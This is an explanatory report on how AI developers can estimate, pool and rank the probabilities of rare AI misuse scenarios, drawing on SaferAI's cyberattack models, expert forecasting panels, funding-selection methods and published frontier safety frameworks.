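Collecting 3,000 cases of a yearly risk in one country would take 3,000 years. An analyst could instead pool 100 countries over 30 years, but the cases would not be independent and the risk would not stay the same for that long. In principle, an analyst could also pool 3,000 different scenarios that an expert has rated less than 0.1% likely, but this would test only their average probability. The test could miss a few likely misuses among thousands of practically impossible ones.

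For the same reason, it will be hard to tell whether the panel was right to change its estimate after the laboratory trial. The probability of a year without a large outbreak is 99.7% under the earlier estimate and 99.8% under the later one. If 2028 has no large outbreak, that will give almost no reason to prefer either estimate.

A few dozen suitable questions are enough for a rough check of people's accuracy on events with probabilities of 5% or 10%. But people who do well on those questions may not judge much rarer events well. The tournament offers some evidence on this. Many of its resolved questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that changed slowly. Individual forecasters did not beat either of two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but there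 was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule.

A rule that always predicts no change would do well until the first catastrophe. Suppose one forecaster assigns a 0.1% probability to each of 38 independent dangers, another assigns 1%, and none of them occurs. That outcome has a probability of 96% if the first forecaster is right and 68% if the second is. It therefore favours the first forecaster by a factor of only 1.4, although their estimates of each risk differ by a factor of ten.

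The Forecasting Research Institute also checked whether the tournament's more accurate forecasters held different views about long-term risks to humanity, and found that the correlations were all close to zero. In the survey about the laboratory trial, the 15 most accurate forecasters initially gave a median probability of 0.18% for a large outbreak in 2028, compared with 0.3% for the whole panel. But the middle half of those 15 forecasters' estimates ran from 0.01% to 0.725%, so even people who had judged the trial well differed by a factor of more than 70 on the risk it was meant to help estimate.

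## How can a probability be put on a rare attack by an adversary who adapts?

Records of past attacks can't settle forecasters' disagreements about events as rare as a large outbreak. But an analyst can break a rare attack into parts, some of which have records. For example, investigators may know roughly how many groups spread fake financial news and how often they do it, even though nobody can count banking crises caused by fake reports.

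### From parts to a probability

SaferAI took this approach with its nine cyberattack scenarios. It treated the expected harm from a scenario as a product of four numbers:

harm per year = actors × attempts per actor × probability of success × harm per success

Murray and colleagues first estimated a baseline for a world in which AI gives attackers no significant help. For ransomware attacks on small companies, they assumed 10 criminal groups, 200 attempts per group per year, a 6.4% chance of success and about $0.8 million in damage per successful attack. That gives 128 successful attacks and $102 million in damage a year. They got the 6.4% by multiplying the chances of success at each step, because an attempt succeeds only if every step does.

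Some of these figures involved a lot of guesswork, and the range for the number of groups was 1 to 40. As a check, Murray and colleagues extrapolated from their figures to estimate the total yearly ransoms for the roughly 3,000 people they thought were involved in this kind of crime. The result was $600 million, not far from a published estimate of $813 million for 2024.

Multiplying the first three numbers gives λ, the expected number of successes per year. If attempts succeed or fail independently, the chance of at least one success is 1 − e^(−λ), which is close to λ when λ is small. Suppose four groups could attempt to set off a banking crisis, each tries once every two years, and each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success. Then λ is 4 × 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.002, and the probability of a crisis is 0.2% per year. If AI doubled all three numbers, the probability would rise eightfold, to 1.6%.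 A developer that tested only whether its model raises the chance of success would miss most of that increase. In SaferAI's results, none of the four numbers consistently accounted for most of the change due to AI.

To include AI, experts estimate how each number would change if attackers had a system of a given ability. A simulation then draws a value for every number from an expert's range, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. For the ransomware scenario, 100,000 runs gave these yearly losses:

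| AI available to the attackers | 5th percentile | Most likely value | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best of October 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| A system that solves every task in the two benchmarks used | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The baseline of $102 million multiplies best guesses, while the $103 million for the AI of 2025 is the peak of a lopsided distribution with a higher average. The $1 million difference therefore doesn't measure how much AI added. The most common simulated value for the chance of success was likewise 1.6%, well below the baseline's 6.4%, although the average rose. The estimates in the table also come from language models playing experts. SaferAI's nine human experts judged the same scenario and expected AI to increase losses much more, in some comparisons by more than ten times as much.

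The shape of an expert's range can matter as much as the best guess. In two of the nine scenarios, the AI of 2025 appeared to reduce the expected loss. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts, who often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had. SaferAI's formula gives an average of 6.5 attacks for the earlier range (1 to 30, most likely 2), but only 3 for a narrower range with a higher best guess (1 to 5, most likely 3).

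The $1.75 billion is a high estimate of the average annual loss, not the loss in a bad year, because the simulation varies what the experts believe about the average year. An expected loss of $100 million a year could mean 100 attacks that cost $1 million each, or a 1% chance of one attack that costs $10 billion, and a developer would prepare for these very differently. Murray and colleagues say their method probably underestimates the total when a few extreme attacks cause much of the damage, and they recommend modelling such attacks separately.

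A misuse that nobody has attempted yet has a baseline of zero actors and zero attempts, and any multiple of zero is still zero. Experts therefore have to guess the absolute numbers, which Murray and colleagues describe as a different problem from estimating a change. They say that analysts would need another approach for attacks that nobody has imagined.

### How finely to divide an attack

SaferAI breaks down the probability of success more finely than the other numbers in its model. Experts can then judge one narrow step at a time, and developers can match each step to a test of one capability. The finished model also shows which steps are bottlenecks, where a safeguard or a better test would be most valuable.

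However, Murray and colleagues also describe drawbacks of finer detail. An expert who judges whether a state's hackers would get into a network can draw on knowledge of how such attempts usually end. If the analyst divides the question into specific methods, the total leaves out every method not on the list. Experts may also picture different methods when they answer, so the product of their answers may not describe any attack that could really happen. These errors add to the effects of conjunction and unpacking, and each extra step takes more of the experts' time.

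SaferAI's compromise is to keep dividing the problem until an expert can estimate each part, but to stop where there are data on an outcome and none on how it comes about. For example, industry figures suggest that about 30% of ransom negotiations end in payment. Splitting that figure by victims' possible reasons for paying would probably add more error than it removed.

SaferAI also tested whether a reviewer would notice bad numbers. It falsified three of twelve probabilities, along with the reasons given for those three, and sent all twelve to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to the three false ones. This suggests that review can catch gross errors in a field with plenty of past incidents. But the test involved only one expert, and a reviewer has much less evidence for judging an attack that has no precedent.

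### Evidence for each number

After decomposing a risk, an analyst still has to find evidence for each number. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) sorts the evidence about a malicious use into three stages. The last column of the table below shows which of SaferAI's numbers each stage can inform.

| Stage | Question | Typical evidence | Use in a decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | Can the system do this at all? | Red teaming | Whether AI can help with a step |
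| Performance | How well does it do it, compared with other tools? | Benchmarks, experiments, cost estimates | Probability of success, harm per success |
| Observed use | Do people use it this way? | Monitoring by developers, journalism, incident databases | Actors, attempts per actor |

Plausibility here concerns only what the system can do, so it is narrower than the plausibility of a whole scenario. Goldstein and Sastry suggest allowing a safety margin, so that a system that comes close also passes this stage, because developers often improve a model after its initial training.

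A result at one stage does not answer the question at the next. In 2023, students at MIT got a chatbot to suggest pathogens that might cause a pandemic, which attracted policymakers' attention. But the exercise did not compare the chatbot with a search engine, so it could not show any uplift. Kreps and Kriner did make a comparison in a field experiment, sending 7,132 US state legislators letters written by people and by AI. The legislators answered the AI's letters only a few percent less often. Somebody could apparently use AI to fake public opinion quite well, but the experiment could not measure how many people want to.

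Analysts often get that last number wrong because they assume that adversaries think as they do. In an example from Goldstein and Sastry, US government analysts in the 1980s feared that if encryption source code became public, the Soviet Union would use it to break into American networks. That did not happen, but criminals used encryption to hide their activities. Monitoring can correct such mistakes, but only after the misuse has begun and only to the extent that the people responsible fail to conceal it.

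### How pooling decides the tail

When several experts estimate the probability of a tail scenario, the analyst's method of combining their estimates can matter more than any one expert's opinion. Suppose five experts put the probability of the banking crisis next year at 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 20%, and the crisis would cost $200 billion.

| Pooling rule | Probability | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
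| Mean | 4.3% | $8.6 billion |
| Geometric mean (the fifth root of the product) | 0.36% | $0.7 billion |
| Median | 0.3% | $0.6 billion |

The mean is 14 times the median, and one person's answer accounts for 93% of it. If that person had answered 2% instead of 20%, the mean would fall to 0.7% and the geometric mean to 0.23%, while the median would not change. The geometric mean is more sensitive than the mean to very low answers. If the first expert had said 0.0001% instead of 0.01%, the geometric mean would fall to 0.14%, while the mean would barely change. A single answer of zero would reduce the geometric mean to zero.

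The mean is defensible when any of the experts might be right and the analyst can't tell which. If each has a one-in-five chance of being right, the probability of the crisis is the mean of their answers. The mean also suits decisions about expected loss, which rises in proportion to probability. SaferAI in effect uses the mean, and Cooke's method weights it by each expert's performance. However, one careless or exaggerated answer can determine the mean.

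Using the median makes sense when extreme answers are more likely to be mistakes than insights, as in a large survey where some people have misread the question. For a tail scenario, discounting extreme answers is a serious drawback, because the median would still be 0.3% if the fifth expert had answered 90% for excellent reasons.

The geometric mean suits experts who have seen the same evidence and whose estimates are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) suggests a similar method, logarithmic pooling, for experts who interpret shared evidence differently. The analyst takes the geometric mean of the probabilities that the event will happen, does the same for the probabilities that it won't, and rescales the two results to add up to 1. For the five experts, this gives 0.38%. If everyone then learns the same new fact, the analyst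 can update either the individual estimates or the pooled one and get the same answer.

Averaging is wrong if each expert has separate evidence. Lohn gives the example of two experts who put a catastrophe at 15% and 20%. If their evidence is independent and both started from even odds, Bayes' theorem gives a combined probability of 4.2%, lower than either estimate, because each has found different reasons to doubt the catastrophe. The same formula would combine the five experts' estimates for the banking crisis into a probability of less than one in a trillion, which is absurd because people who work in the same field have mostly read the same things. With answers this far apart, the developer would learn more by asking the fifth expert to explain the 20% than by refining the average.

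### Why two panels in 2026 seem so far apart

The 272-expert Delphi study put the probability of a catastrophe by 2030 from cyberattacks and weapons at 21%, assuming no new measures against AI risks. In May and June 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public, asked its members about AI catastrophes. The median expert gave a 0.08% probability of one by 2030 if AI progresses slowly and 1% if it progresses rapidly, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

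| | Delphi study: cyberattacks and weapons | Longitudinal panel: global catastrophe | Longitudinal panel: major harm event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or harm such as the collapse of democracy | Death of more than 10% of people | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage |
| Deadline | Late 2030 | 2030 | 2050 |
| Assumption | No new measures | Slow or rapid progress | None |
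| Statistic | Mean | Median | Median |
| Experts' answer | 21% | 0.08% or 1% | 62% |

Much of the difference between 21% and 0.08% comes from how the two studies define a catastrophe, and one person could give both estimates without contradiction. A tenth of the world's population is more than 800 million people, so an event that killed several million could count as a catastrophe in the first study but not in the second.

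The third column is harder to reconcile with the first. The experts thought that if a major harm event occurred at all, there was a one-in-four chance of it happening by 2031. Multiplying 62% by a quarter gives about 16% by 2031, although a product of two medians is only a rough guide. Almost any disaster that kills a million people or costs more than $100 billion would also count as a major harm event. If the panels agreed, the probability of a major harm event from any use of AI should be higher than the 21% for cyberattacks and weapons alone, but it seems to be lower.

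Differences in what counts may still explain part of this. The Delphi scale includes political harms that need not kill anyone. An expert could also have counted losses that build up over five years, whereas the other panel was asked about a single event. Gradual losses can reach the threshold without any one disaster. The FBI received reports of nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses in 2025, and five years at that rate would exceed $100 billion, though only some of that crime involves AI. The Delphi study's categories also overlap. Saeri and colleagues note that help with a biological weapon could belong under either weapons or dangerous capabilities.

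The choice of statistic could explain much of the remaining gap, because a minority of very high answers raises the mean but hardly affects the median. Saeri and colleagues have published their data, so anyone can calculate the medians and see how much the gap shrinks. Any difference left could reflect real disagreement, perhaps because specialists in AI risk worry more than other AI experts. To find out, someone would have to ask both panels the same question.

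Real disagreement is easier to identify within the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, because everyone answered the same questions. The public's median probability for a major harm event by 2050 was 35%, compared with 62% for the experts and 70% for the superforecasters. The experts' answers also depended heavily on how fast they assumed AI would progress. Assuming rapid rather than slow progress raised their forecast of cybercrime losses in 2031 by about half, from $46 billion to $70 billion, and their probability of a global catastrophe by 2030 more than twelvefold.

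However, the 62% includes accidents as well as misuse, so it is not the probability a developer would need to plan its defences against criminals. The forecasters most often expected a major harm event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and mentioned deliberate use of AI as a weapon less often.

### Attackers who respond to defences

An attacker, unlike a storm, may change plans in response to defences. The US National Research Council made this objection in *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), a review of a government study that had assigned probabilities to terrorists' choices. The council urged the department to treat terrorists as intelligent adversaries who adapt to defences. Gerald Brown and Louis Anthony Cox went further in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*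 (2011), arguing that even well-calibrated experts can mislead a defender, because attackers may know things that the experts don't and act on different probabilities.

Suppose a gang is going to defraud either bank customers or shops. An analyst gives an 80% probability to bank customers, who would lose $5 million on average, and 20% to shops, which would lose $4 million. The expected loss is $4.8 million. A developer then introduces a safeguard that makes the bank fraud impossible. If the analyst keeps the probability for shops at 20%, the expected loss falls by 83%, to $0.8 million. But if the gang turns to shops instead, the expected loss is $4 million, a fall of only 17%.

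A very low estimate can also make an attack more likely, because the developer may not defend against that attack, and an attacker who discovers this has a reason to choose it.

These arguments count against a fixed probability, but an analyst can still estimate how likely each attack is under a particular set of defences, and repeat the estimate for each safeguard the developer is considering. If experts think that the gang has a 50% chance of switching to shops and will otherwise give up, the expected loss with the safeguard is $2.4 million. The 50% measures the defender's uncertainty about the gang's decision, so it is reasonable even though the gang won't choose at random.

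An analyst can also use game theory to work out the attacker's best response to each defence. This requires knowing what attackers want, what they know, and the money, effort and risk each option involves, and the analyst may have no better information about these than about probabilities. Assuming that attackers always find their best option may also overestimate ordinary criminals, who mostly keep to familiar methods.

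Adaptation is easier to handle when attacks are common. Lohn points out that cyber intrusions happen often enough for analysts to collect statistics, and in principle those statistics can show how many attackers switch after a new defence appears. Analysts have to rely on judgement for an attack that has never happened.

SaferAI's models leave out much of this interaction. They do not link the number of attackers to the chance of success, although Murray and colleagues expect more people to attempt an attack that works more often. If AI doubled the chance of success and this doubled the number of attackers, successful attacks would quadruple. The models also omit defenders' responses to AI, which would reduce losses. Murray and colleagues left these out because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster. They acknowledge that attackers, defenders and police keep reacting to one another, so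 analysts will have to revise the models constantly and replace some.

### Doing without a single probability

Lohn objects that a single probability hides how little the experts know. Suppose you have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Going by those three, you might put the chance of rolling a star at 1/3. But you have seen a star on only one of the six sides, and the three unseen sides could also have stars. Lohn calls the share of sides known to have a star (1/6) the Belief and the share that could have one (4/6) the Plausibility.

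For an AI catastrophe, an expert would divide 100% among evidence that it will happen (C), evidence that it won't (N), and ignorance. Lohn calculates the probability as C / (C + N). An expert with 25% for, 75% against and no ignorance therefore gives a probability of 25%. So does an expert with 0.1% for, 0.3% against and 99.6% ignorance, who knows almost nothing about the risk. A developer might prepare for the risk in the first case and pay for research in the second.

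The extra numbers can also help readers see what people disagree about. In an earlier study, a group worried about AI put the probability of an existential catastrophe at 25%, and a group of sceptics put it at 0.1%. Lohn shows that both groups could have assigned the same 0.05% to the evidence for a catastrophe, if the sceptics assigned 49.95% to the evidence against it and the worried group only 0.15%. They would then disagree only about the evidence against it. Nobody asked either group for these numbers, so this is only a possible explanation.

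This method doesn't make it any easier to combine experts' judgments. The table shows Lohn's results for the two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe.

| What the other 85% and 80% represent | Combination rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either rule | 32% | 100% |
| Evidence against | Dempster's | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Evidence against | Yager's | 3% | 32% |

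Yager's rule treats conflict between the experts as ignorance, while Dempster's rule spreads it proportionally over the other results. Lohn acknowledges that different rules can produce strange and varied answers, and that people may be worse at judging the strength of evidence than at judging probability because they have had less practice.

A decision-maker who gives up the single number loses an easy way to weigh costs. The five experts' estimates of the banking crisis range from 0.01% to 20%, so the expected loss is between $20 million and $40 billion. A safeguard that would prevent the crisis for $10 million is worth buying anywhere in that range. If it costs $1 billion, it is worth buying at the mean of the five estimates but not at the median. If the developer always prepared for the top of the range, it would soon run out of money, because so little is known about new tail scenarios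 that nearly all of them have a high upper limit. It also could not use the upper limits to choose among scenarios that nobody can rule out.

Intervals also make it harder to enforce a limit on risk. US aviation guidance requires the most dangerous kinds of system failure to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, and a regulator can compare a single estimate with that figure. If the estimate is an interval that spans the limit, the regulator needs another rule to decide whether the system complies. Broad bands are a compromise. The UK's National Risk Register places threats as different as pandemics and cyberattacks on one grid of likelihood and impact. But a band wide enough to cover the uncertainty about a tail scenario may put risks that differ by a factor of ten in the same box.

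Lohn recommends still asking for probabilities, but also asking how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, looked at five fields, including nuclear power and aviation, and found that all of them combine probabilities with firm guarantees against unacceptable events, which don't depend on an estimated probability. An AI developer would find such guarantees hard to give, because its models' behaviour emerges from training and not from a design that engineers can check part by part.

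## How should novelty count when scenarios are ranked?

A panel may have judged a few hundred scenarios, but a developer might have time to test for only twenty a year. The choice of those twenty depends heavily on how the developer turns the panel's scores into a ranking, as three invented scenarios show. The developer estimates probability and harm as if its own safeguards were absent, and the last column is the share of that risk its safeguards already remove.

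| Scenario | Probability per year | Harm if it happens | Share already covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known misuse | 5% | $100 million | 90% |
| Overlooked misuse | 1% | $100 million | 0% |
| Exotic misuse | 0.01% | $1,000 million | 0% |

### What the usual rules select

Many panels use one combined rating. Suppose members rate likelihood, harm and novelty from 1 to 5 and add up the ratings. The known misuse might get 5, 3 and 1 (total 9), the overlooked one 4, 3 and 3 (10), and the exotic one 1, 5 and 5 (11). The exotic misuse comes first because its harm and novelty make up for its tiny probability. An impossible scenario could get the same ratings. Multiplying the ratings would put the overlooked misuse first, but the scale would still distort the comparison. The known misuse is 500 times as likely as the exotic one, but its likelihood rating is only five times as high.

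A developer can set a plausibility threshold to exclude impossible scenarios, then rank the rest by novelty. This rule suits a contest to collect ideas, but it ignores differences in probability above the threshold. All three scenarios in the table would pass, and the exotic one would probably rank first again, although the overlooked one has ten times its expected harm.

The threshold is also hard to set. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) describes planning for the worst plausible version of each risk, "after excluding highly unlikely extremes". This can remove tail scenarios if the threshold is strict. But a lax threshold may remove almost nothing, especially now that people can use language models to make a weak idea read well. *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery* (Bulla and Mikula, 2026) reports that the share of grant proposals below a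 quality threshold fell from about 20% to about 5%, and links the fall to AI-assisted writing.

Ranking by expected harm (probability × harm) uses both numbers properly, but it puts the known misuse first even though safeguards already remove most of that risk. The known misuse scores $5 million a year, the overlooked one $1 million and the exotic one $0.1 million. A developer following this ranking would keep working on a problem it has largely dealt with.

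Any ranking based on uncertain estimates also tends to put overestimated items at the top. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that this happens even if the estimates are unbiased. Suppose 300 scenarios all have a true probability of 0.1%, and the panel's estimates are typically off by a factor of three in either direction. The highest estimate will then usually be more than 20 times too high. Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian methods, which move each estimate towards what is typical of similar cases, and move it further when the estimate is less certain. But for a new kind of misuse, the analyst may not know which cases are similar.

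### Counting coverage instead of novelty

A developer can correct the expected-harm ranking by counting only the risk that remains. The following product is an illustration, not an established formula:

priority = probability × harm × share of the risk not yet covered

With harm in millions of dollars, the three scenarios score as follows:

| Scenario | Calculation | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| Known misuse | 0.05 × 100 × 0.1 | 0.5 |
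| Overlooked misuse | 0.01 × 100 × 1 | 1.0 |
| Exotic misuse | 0.0001 × 1,000 × 1 | 0.1 |

The overlooked misuse now ranks first, although it is only a fifth as likely as the known one. Its novelty matters because nobody has guarded against it. A separate bonus for novelty would count that advantage twice. A tenfold bonus for the most unusual ideas would give the exotic misuse the same score as the overlooked one.

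Evaluators tend to mark down unfamiliar ideas. If this leads a panel to underestimate the probability of new scenarios, the developer should correct the probability rather than add a novelty bonus, because a bonus would also raise the ranking of new scenarios that the panel had judged correctly.

Novelty is not quite the same as lack of coverage. A safeguard built for one kind of fraud may stop another that is not on the developer's list, while the safeguard for a listed misuse may barely work. The developer therefore has to measure coverage, and small errors in that measurement can change the ranking. If the safeguards against the known misuse remove 70% of the risk instead of 90%, that misuse's priority triples to 1.5 and it moves to the top.

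*Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), a House of Lords committee report on national emergencies, similarly recommended plotting impact against vulnerability as well as against likelihood, and keeping a short separate list of risks with very severe consequences. Vulnerability resembles the uncovered share in the formula. The committee found that the British government's assessment was biased against unlikely risks with severe effects, and noted that estimates of likelihood can be uncertain by a factor of ten or more, particularly for malicious risks. The government's 2026 guide still plots likelihood against impact, with all likelihoods below 0.2% in a single band.

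The formula measures how much risk remains but not what it would cost to reduce it, so a developer also has to estimate how much risk each safeguard would remove for the money. Because attackers may switch targets, the developer has to recalculate the priorities after introducing a safeguard.

### When to investigate before ranking

The exotic misuse comes last by a wide margin, but nobody can estimate a probability of 0.01% precisely. If the true figure is 30 times higher, or 0.3%, the exotic misuse has a priority of 3.0 and should come first. If the true figure is 30 times lower, the ranking doesn't change.

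A developer can calculate whether an uncertain fact is worth learning before making a decision. The expected benefit of learning it is called the value of information. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* explains that analysts usually express this value as an expected gain in money when the decision-maker is risk-neutral.

Suppose the developer can afford to cover only one of the three scenarios this year, and that each safeguard costs the same and would remove all the remaining risk. The developer thinks there is a 10% chance that the exotic misuse has a probability of 0.3% and a 90% chance that it has a probability of 0.01%. Its expected priority is 0.1 × 3.0 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.39, so the overlooked misuse still comes first. But if an investigation showed that the higher probability was right, the developer would cover the exotic misuse instead and prevent an expected $3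 million in harm rather than $1 million. The investigation is therefore worth 0.1 × (3.0 − 1.0) = 0.2, or $200,000.

| Chance that the higher figure is right | Best choice without an investigation | Value of an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Overlooked misuse | $10,000 |
| 10% | Overlooked misuse | $200,000 |
| 31% | Almost a tie | $620,000 |
| 90% | Exotic misuse | $90,000 |

A $20,000 investigation is worthwhile in every row except the first. It is most valuable when the two options are almost tied, because the developer is then most likely to choose wrongly without it. If the developer could afford all three safeguards and planned to introduce them anyway, the investigation would be worth nothing, because no result would change the developer's decision.

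These figures hold only if the investigation reveals the truth, and no short study can establish how likely a rare attack is. A short study might show whether a model can perform the hardest step, or why one expert gave a much higher estimate than the others. Suppose the investigation would detect a real danger only half the time but would never report one that didn't exist. In the 10% case, its value would fall to $100,000, still five times its cost.

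In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to produce 75 questions whose answers would change people's minds about AI risk. Eight superforecasters then estimated how they would revise their forecasts of human extinction by 2100 after each possible answer. By this measure, the questions that would be settled by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting websites. This suggests that asking experts what would change their minds is a good way to find useful investigations. However, an answer can greatly change a forecast without changing which safeguard a developer should build.

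### Reserved places for unusual scenarios

All these calculations depend on a panel's estimates, which may be wrong in the same direction for every unfamiliar scenario. To guard against this, a developer can reserve a few places on its list for scenarios that the ranking would leave out. Research funders face a similar problem, because they want original projects but their reviewers often prefer safe ones.

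Some funders give each reviewer a wildcard or "golden ticket", which is the right to choose one proposal per call for funding, whatever the other reviewers think (EUI Library, *Wildcard in the review panel*). In the Villum Foundation's version, three members of a 21-person panel independently rate each anonymous application. Each reviewer can cast one decisive vote, and the foundation tries to fund every application that receives one (*Villum Experiment selection process*, 2025).

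CoARA's *Wildcard in the review panel* warns that reviewers who choose their wildcard after a discussion may not dare to back a project that everyone else dislikes. If they choose beforehand, they may waste it on a project that would have won anyway. To avoid both problems, a developer could ask panel members to name several favourite scenarios in private before the discussion, then use the first one that doesn't make the ordinary list.

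The best evidence on backing ideas that have only one strong supporter comes from ARPA-E, a US agency that funds energy technology. Outside experts score the proposals, but a program director can overrule them. Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, studied 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015. Of 165 completed projects, 55% would not have been funded if the agency had simply ranked proposals by average score. Directors favoured proposals that at least one reviewer had rated highly, even if another had rated them poorly. The low-scoring projects did about as well as the rest on early measures such as publications and patents.

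This shows that experts can depart from a ranking without an obvious short-term loss. An automatic rule might not work as well, because the directors read the proposals and rejected many that had a supporter. Goldstein and Kearney also could not compare the funded projects with the high-scoring ones they displaced.

Reserving places for scenarios that divide the panel is harder to justify. *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* (Barnett, Glisson and Gallo, 2018) examined 227 funded biomedical applications and found that citations were associated with better average scores but not with disagreement. The sample contained hardly any applications with a single enthusiastic supporter, because such applications had average scores too low to win funding. Most of the disagreement came from one reviewer giving a poor score to an application that others liked.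 The study is therefore better evidence on whether to overrule a single critic than on whether to trust a single supporter.

Disagreement also has many causes. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. They traced 24% of the variation in disagreement to the application and 3% to reviewers' stable habits, while 55% was residual. A panel may split by chance or because a scenario is badly worded, so a developer should read the members' reasons before giving the scenario a place.

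Scientists seem to value disagreement in a project's scores. In *Choose Your Moments*, Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) asked biomedical researchers to choose between projects with invented sets of scores. The researchers accepted a slightly lower average in return for more disagreement, and those closest to a project's field were the most willing to do so. The experiment measured only researchers' preferences, so it doesn't show whether the projects they prefer are more likely to succeed.

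Research grants are a fair comparison for deciding which scenarios to investigate. A funder loses only the grant if a project fails, and a developer loses only a few days' work if a scenario turns out to be harmless. The comparison is weaker for safeguards, because a developer that guards against a scenario with only one supporter instead of a likely misuse may leave people exposed to real harm. Funders can also count publications after a few years, but a developer may never learn whether the supporter was right to fear a rare attack.

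### Drawing lots

Some funders choose at random among proposals that their reviewers can't reliably tell apart. According to *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), the New Zealand Health Research Council began doing this in 2013 and the Swiss National Science Foundation in 2019.

In the Austrian Science Fund's 1000 Ideas programme, a board first removes anonymous applications that are scientifically implausible or not risky enough, a jury then picks out the fundable ones, and a partly random draw decides among them. Vingre's *Funding high-risk research* describes an evaluation of the programme by the consultancy Technopolis. Compared with the fund's ordinary grants, success depended less on applicants' past citations and more on signs of novelty. The results also varied more, and about a quarter of the grant holders said their projects had failed to meet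 their original aims. Technopolis attributes the change in selection to the lottery, but the programme also asks for risky ideas, hides applicants' names at first and gives small grants, any of which could have contributed.

A lottery with a sharp boundary still leaves arbitrary decisions. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) tested existing designs on real reviews from the Swiss foundation and two AI conferences. Changing one review by one point could change an applicant's chance of selection by more than 0.3. A smoother lottery would raise the chance gradually with the score.

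A lottery makes sense for a developer choosing among scenarios whose priorities are too uncertain to separate, but leaving a likely, severe and uncovered misuse to chance would be hard to defend. Randomness also has a benefit that funders don't need, because attackers can't count on a gap staying open if any low-priority scenario might be tested this year.

### Keeping the best scenario of each kind

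A ranking can also fill up with variations on one theme. If a panel overestimates fraud, for example, many fraud scenarios will rise together and push out everything else. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015) presents MAP-Elites, an algorithm that prevents this in searches for good designs. It looks for the best solution in each region of a space instead of one overall winner. The user chooses the features that matter, such as a robot's size and weight, and divides their possible values into cells. The algorithm generates a candidate, measures its features and performance, and puts it in the matching cell if that cell is empty or holds a worse-performing one.

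A developer could sort scenarios by five kinds of actor and four kinds of target, then keep the highest-priority one in each of the 20 cells. An unusual scenario would then have to outrank only those with the same kind of actor and target. SaferAI's grid had similar categories, but its pruning rules favoured familiar attacks.

MAP-Elites can measure how well a simulated robot performs, but a developer has only a panel's estimates, so the top scenario in a cell may be the one the panel overestimated most. Some cells may also contain nothing worth testing, and the effort of testing them should go to crowded cells instead. Setting a minimum priority for scenarios would help, provided the developer first investigates those with very uncertain estimates.

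MAP-Elites also can't add new kinds of cells during a search, a drawback the 2015 paper acknowledges. A misuse with an unforeseen kind of victim would fit no cell, or would be placed in one where it competed with unrelated scenarios. People can revise categories more easily, so a developer could keep one cell for scenarios that fit nowhere else and create a new category when several of them have something in common.

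## How do AI developers gather and choose scenarios, and how well does it hold up?

AI developers usually call this work threat modelling. The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, describes it in *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) as a systematic way to anticipate how different attackers might use advanced AI to cause harm. Developers build the results into safety frameworks, which are company policies on the most serious risks from their models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) counted twelve developers that had published one.

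Threat modelling for cyberattacks typically begins with the worst outcomes, such as the destruction of critical infrastructure, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). Developers can identify these outcomes by studying past disasters, such as NotPetya, malware that spread around the world in 2017. They also make assumptions about the tools, skills and resources an attack requires, and about how capable the attackers are.

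An analyst who starts from the harm can look for several routes to it, and is then less likely to mistake the probability of one route for the probability of the harm. But past disasters mostly suggest outcomes that developers already know about. An analyst who starts from a national catastrophe also has little reason to consider everyday crimes, such as fraud using fake photos of damaged goods.

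The newest frameworks from five large developers are OpenAI's second *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) and its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, and Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026). OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise the *Preparedness Framework*, but its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026), which describes tests of a new model, still follows the framework's categories.

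| Developer | Part played by outsiders | What makes a risk count |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Academics, specialists, industry bodies and governments give feedback "where appropriate" | Five criteria in one framework; in the other, severe harm, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
| Anthropic | Reviewers assess some of its finished risk reports | The most severe harms, such as a weapon with consequences like those of COVID-19 |
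| Google DeepMind | They help guide its approach "where required or appropriate" | A capability that could bring a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody added safeguards |
| Meta | Experts join threat modelling "where appropriate" | A catastrophic outcome from chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control |
| Microsoft | Experts inform its risk models | A threat to national security or to public safety on a large scale |

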